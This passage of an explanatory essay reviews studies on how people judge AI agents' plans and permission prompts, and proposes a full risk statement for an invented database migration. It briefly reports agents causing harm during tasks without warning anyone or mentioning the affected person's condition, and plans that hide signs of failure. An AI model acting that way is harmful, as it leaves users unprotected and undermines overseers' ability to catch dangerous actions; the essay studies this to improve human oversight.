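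| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the three flawed plans and 87% trusted the three sound ones. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of plan quality from that of risk. But the higher risk should have made people trust the flawed plans less, which makes the high trust in them more worrying.

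Trust had little to do with the outcome either. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and because the agent could perform only one action per step, it always missed one. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. He and colleagues count people as well calibrated if they trusted the trip plan, which led to a wrong result 94% of the time, and as badly calibrated if they trusted the credit card plan, which usually worked. So even an expert's rating of a plan can be a poor guide to the outcome.

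Letting people edit the plans raised correct outcomes on the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people's edits also made sound plans worse, lowering correct outcomes on the alarm task from 92% to 78%. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, correcting the agent's actions raised correct outcomes on the trip task from 6% to 23%. Neither editing plans nor correcting actions improved the match between trust and quality overall, and both made the work more demanding.

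Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people who used ChatGPT to plan things like weight loss, holidays and getting started in film-making. ChatGPT's encouraging plans sometimes obscured signs of possible failure and made people overconfident. The plans also lacked facts that only the user knew. For example, one plan assumed a daytime arrival for someone due to arrive at night. Wang and Liu recommend that planning tools show confidence levels, common points of failure and contingency plans. They didn't test whether this helps or follow up to see whether the plans worked.

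In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what software practitioners want to know before they permit an agent's action. They interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% were more willing to allow an action that only reads data, 81% were more willing when the action had clear limits, and two thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. These answers are mostly about what an action could affect and whether it fits the task. They are self-reported, though, and a third of people said they had become less careful over time.

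One careful statement about the risk of a whole plan would probably get more attention than dozens of requests to approve single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, although most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans it shows for approval, so they seem to look harder at plans, but a rejection may only be a request for changes. Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among the usual prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to promote a feature that replaces the prompts.

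### Two statements that don't help

No experiment seems to have shown people the same plan with different stated chances of failure and counted how often they approved it, though one could easily exist in such a fast-growing field. The closest studies tested other things. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) showed people a robot's own success estimate, the ways it might fail and its real record on similar tasks, and asked how they would feel about letting it try. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' actions, but its four interfaces differed in what they showed about the action, the rules, the history and the consequences. Any advice on how a plan should state its risk must therefore be inferred, mostly from studies of single recommendations.

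Suppose an agent proposes to move a shop's database of 200,000 customers to a new server over a weekend. (The shop and its figures are invented.) The plan might come with this sentence:

> This follows a proven procedure, and the move should go smoothly.

A reviewer can only use this to decide whether to trust the agent. It gives no reason to prefer this plan to another and doesn't identify anything to check.

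The statement could instead be a bare number:

> 92% likely to succeed.

A reviewer who is told that a plan has a 92% chance of success can compare it with another plan, as long as both numbers come from the same reliable source. But they can't work out the average loss without knowing what a failure would cost. With an 8% chance of failure, the average loss is $160 if failure means a $2,000 delay, and $40,000 if it means damaged customer records at a cost of $500,000. The reviewer also can't tell whether the 92% comes from 50 earlier moves or from the agent's own impression of its plan.

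### What the number means

The estimate needs to define success, which could mean that the copying finishes, that every record arrives intact, or that the shop can take orders on Monday. For the Japan trip in He and colleagues' experiment, a high score would have been correct for the plan but badly wrong for the outcome. The safest definition is an outcome that somebody can check at a stated time, although it can leave out damage that nobody thought to include. Some goals have no clear finish. One of Wang and Liu's participants wanted a better relationship with his girlfriend, and a percentage would add nothing to a plan for that.

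A number should come with an explanation in words, such as "92%, or about one failure in every 12 moves". Words alone are risky because models and people often mean different things by them, as Duan and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues' small experiment with skin images gives some reason to add a frequency. However, an exact figure can make a guess look like a measurement, and people seldom notice when a confidence score is wrong. If there is no evidence for a number, the plan should say so and not give one.

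That evidence should be visible. Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment suggests that people take a track record more seriously than a confidence score, but they may take a short or irrelevant record just as seriously as a good one. The robot study's instructions describe, as an example, a robot that poured milk successfully in three of five attempts, or 60%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its real success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. For 46 successes in 50 attempts, it runs from 81% to 98%. A statement should therefore give the counts as well as the percentage, and mention any important differences between the past cases and this one.

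### Likelihood, damage and recovery

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor but only 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to hand in, although the researchers had given the second task higher stakes. Nobody can take back a sent email, but the students could look at the agent's choice of file before submitting anything.

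This suggests that people care whether they can undo or check an action, separately from how much is at stake. But the tasks differed in other ways, such as the email reaching another person, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. Salerno and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their interviews and recommend that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed.

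A risk statement should say separately how likely a failure is, how much damage it would do, and whether anyone could repair it. Combining them hides what the reviewer could change. Anthropic, for example, graded harm in coding sessions on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible action on local files) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. A single score is convenient for ranking incidents, but a reviewer would also want to know that, with a recent backup, the deletion could be repaired in an hour.

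Three judgements take longer to read than one, and each can be wrong. The estimate of serious damage will often be the least reliable, because serious failures are rare and there are few past cases to base it on. Calling a plan "reversible" is also a prediction, and it may depend on a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

### Where the reviewer should look

A plan can mark the steps where the reviewer may know something the agent doesn't, as the traveller knew about the night arrival. The agent may be confident about some of these steps. In the database plan, it might merge all customers who share an email address, quite confident that they are duplicates, while the sales manager knows that many families share one.

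Simply inviting people to edit a plan may make it worse, since He and colleagues found that people damaged plans that were already sound. A specific question is probably safer, such as "Do any of your customers share an email address?" Marking some steps may make people less careful with the others, since Villavicencio and colleagues found that people checked less when an answer came with scored steps.

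The statement should also name a check and explain how to do it. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more wrong answers when a marked path made checking quick. Approval prompts often make checking harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompts showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

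A check can also give false comfort. Suppose the reviewer opens 20 customer accounts chosen at random after the move. If a share f of all accounts is damaged, the chance of seeing at least one damaged account is

1 − (1 − f)^20

A reviewer who checks 20 accounts at random has an 88% chance of finding a damaged one if a tenth of all accounts are damaged, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. With 200,000 customers, the reviewer would probably miss a fault that had damaged 2,000 accounts. The risk statement should include the faults a check is likely to miss and suggest another check for them, such as comparing the total of all customer balances before and after the change.

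People may ignore the whole statement. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested on-screen warnings about problems in AI answers. Participants said they verified important or doubtful claims more often, and they rated warnings about overconfidence "helpful" 80% of the time. But most of the recorded conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the answers didn't rise significantly. If a step could do serious damage, it would be safer to have software block it until someone has done the check. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them.

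### Who makes the estimate, and when to show it

Something other than the planner should estimate the risk. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, in situations where an action could harm someone. In one set of tests, across eight combinations of model and settings, 83% to 100% of the harmful runs had no explicit warning in the agent's messages, and 61% to 91% had no mention at all of the person's condition, such as a pregnancy. An agent that doesn't mention a danger while causing it may well leave it out of a risk statement too, although it might mention more risks if asked for them directly.

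A second agent isn't enough, however, because Kaddour and colleagues' separate reviewing agents were also much too optimistic. An outside estimator may also know less than the planner. On the web-research tasks, agents' confidence in their own finished answers was quite informative. It might be sensible to have the planner list the risks it knows of, have another system look for more, and calculate the probability from the results of similar past plans. A company using agents for a new kind of work won't have those results.

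Reviewers could also give their own view before they see the estimate, which is one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce overreliance. For a plan, the most useful question to ask them may be how it is most likely to fail, since the answer could reveal a risk that the agent missed. People may dislike the extra step, though, and a reviewer who knows nothing about databases has no useful view to give. It makes sense to reserve this step for plans that could do serious damage and for reviewers who know the subject.

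### A full statement for the database

A statement that follows this advice might read:

- **Success** means that by 6 a.m. on Sunday the new database holds every customer record, all values match the old database, and the shop can take orders.
- **Chance of success:** 92%, or about one failure in every 12 moves. A separate program calculated this from 50 moves of similar size, of which 46 succeeded. None of them merged customer accounts, as this plan does.
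- **Likely failures:** three of the 50 moves ran late, and the team went back to the old database, at a cost of about $2,000. One damaged customer records, which nobody noticed until the shop had reopened. A failure like that could cost $500,000 here.
- **Undoing it:** until step 7, when the shop starts taking orders on the new database, going back takes 20 minutes. After that, going back would lose new orders.
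- **Your knowledge:** step 4 merges customers who share an email address. Do families or offices among your customers share one?
- **Before step 7:** compare the number of customers and the total of their balances in both databases, allowing for any accounts that step 4 merged. Then open 20 accounts at random. This takes an hour and could miss a fault that affects few customers and leaves the totals unchanged.

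With this statement, the reviewer can do more than approve or reject the plan. They can remove the merge from step 4, which also makes the plan more like the 50 past moves. They can also approve steps 1 to 6 and hold back step 7 until someone has made the comparison. People may like this arrangement, since Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the end result. (This is a different study from the one on trivia answers.)

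The reviewer can also see which risk matters most. If past rates hold, delays cost an average of 6% × $2,000 = $120 per move, and damaged records cost 2% × $500,000 = $10,000. Suppose the check before step 7 would catch 80% of damage cases and reduce each to a $2,000 delay. It would take an hour and save an average of 2% × 80% × $498,000, or about $8,000, per move. Halving the number of delays would save only $60, but a reviewer who saw only the chance of success might well choose it, because it would raise that chance from 92% to 95%.

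The figure for damaged records comes from one case in 50, so the true rate could be from well below 1% to about 11%. At the top of that range, the average loss is more than $50,000. The check is worth an hour at almost any rate in the range, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the exact rate.

A plan to rename some files doesn't need a statement this long. Someone who received 20 statements like this a day would soon start to skim them, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with their prompts. For actions that are easy to undo, one line about the effect and how to reverse it is probably enough.
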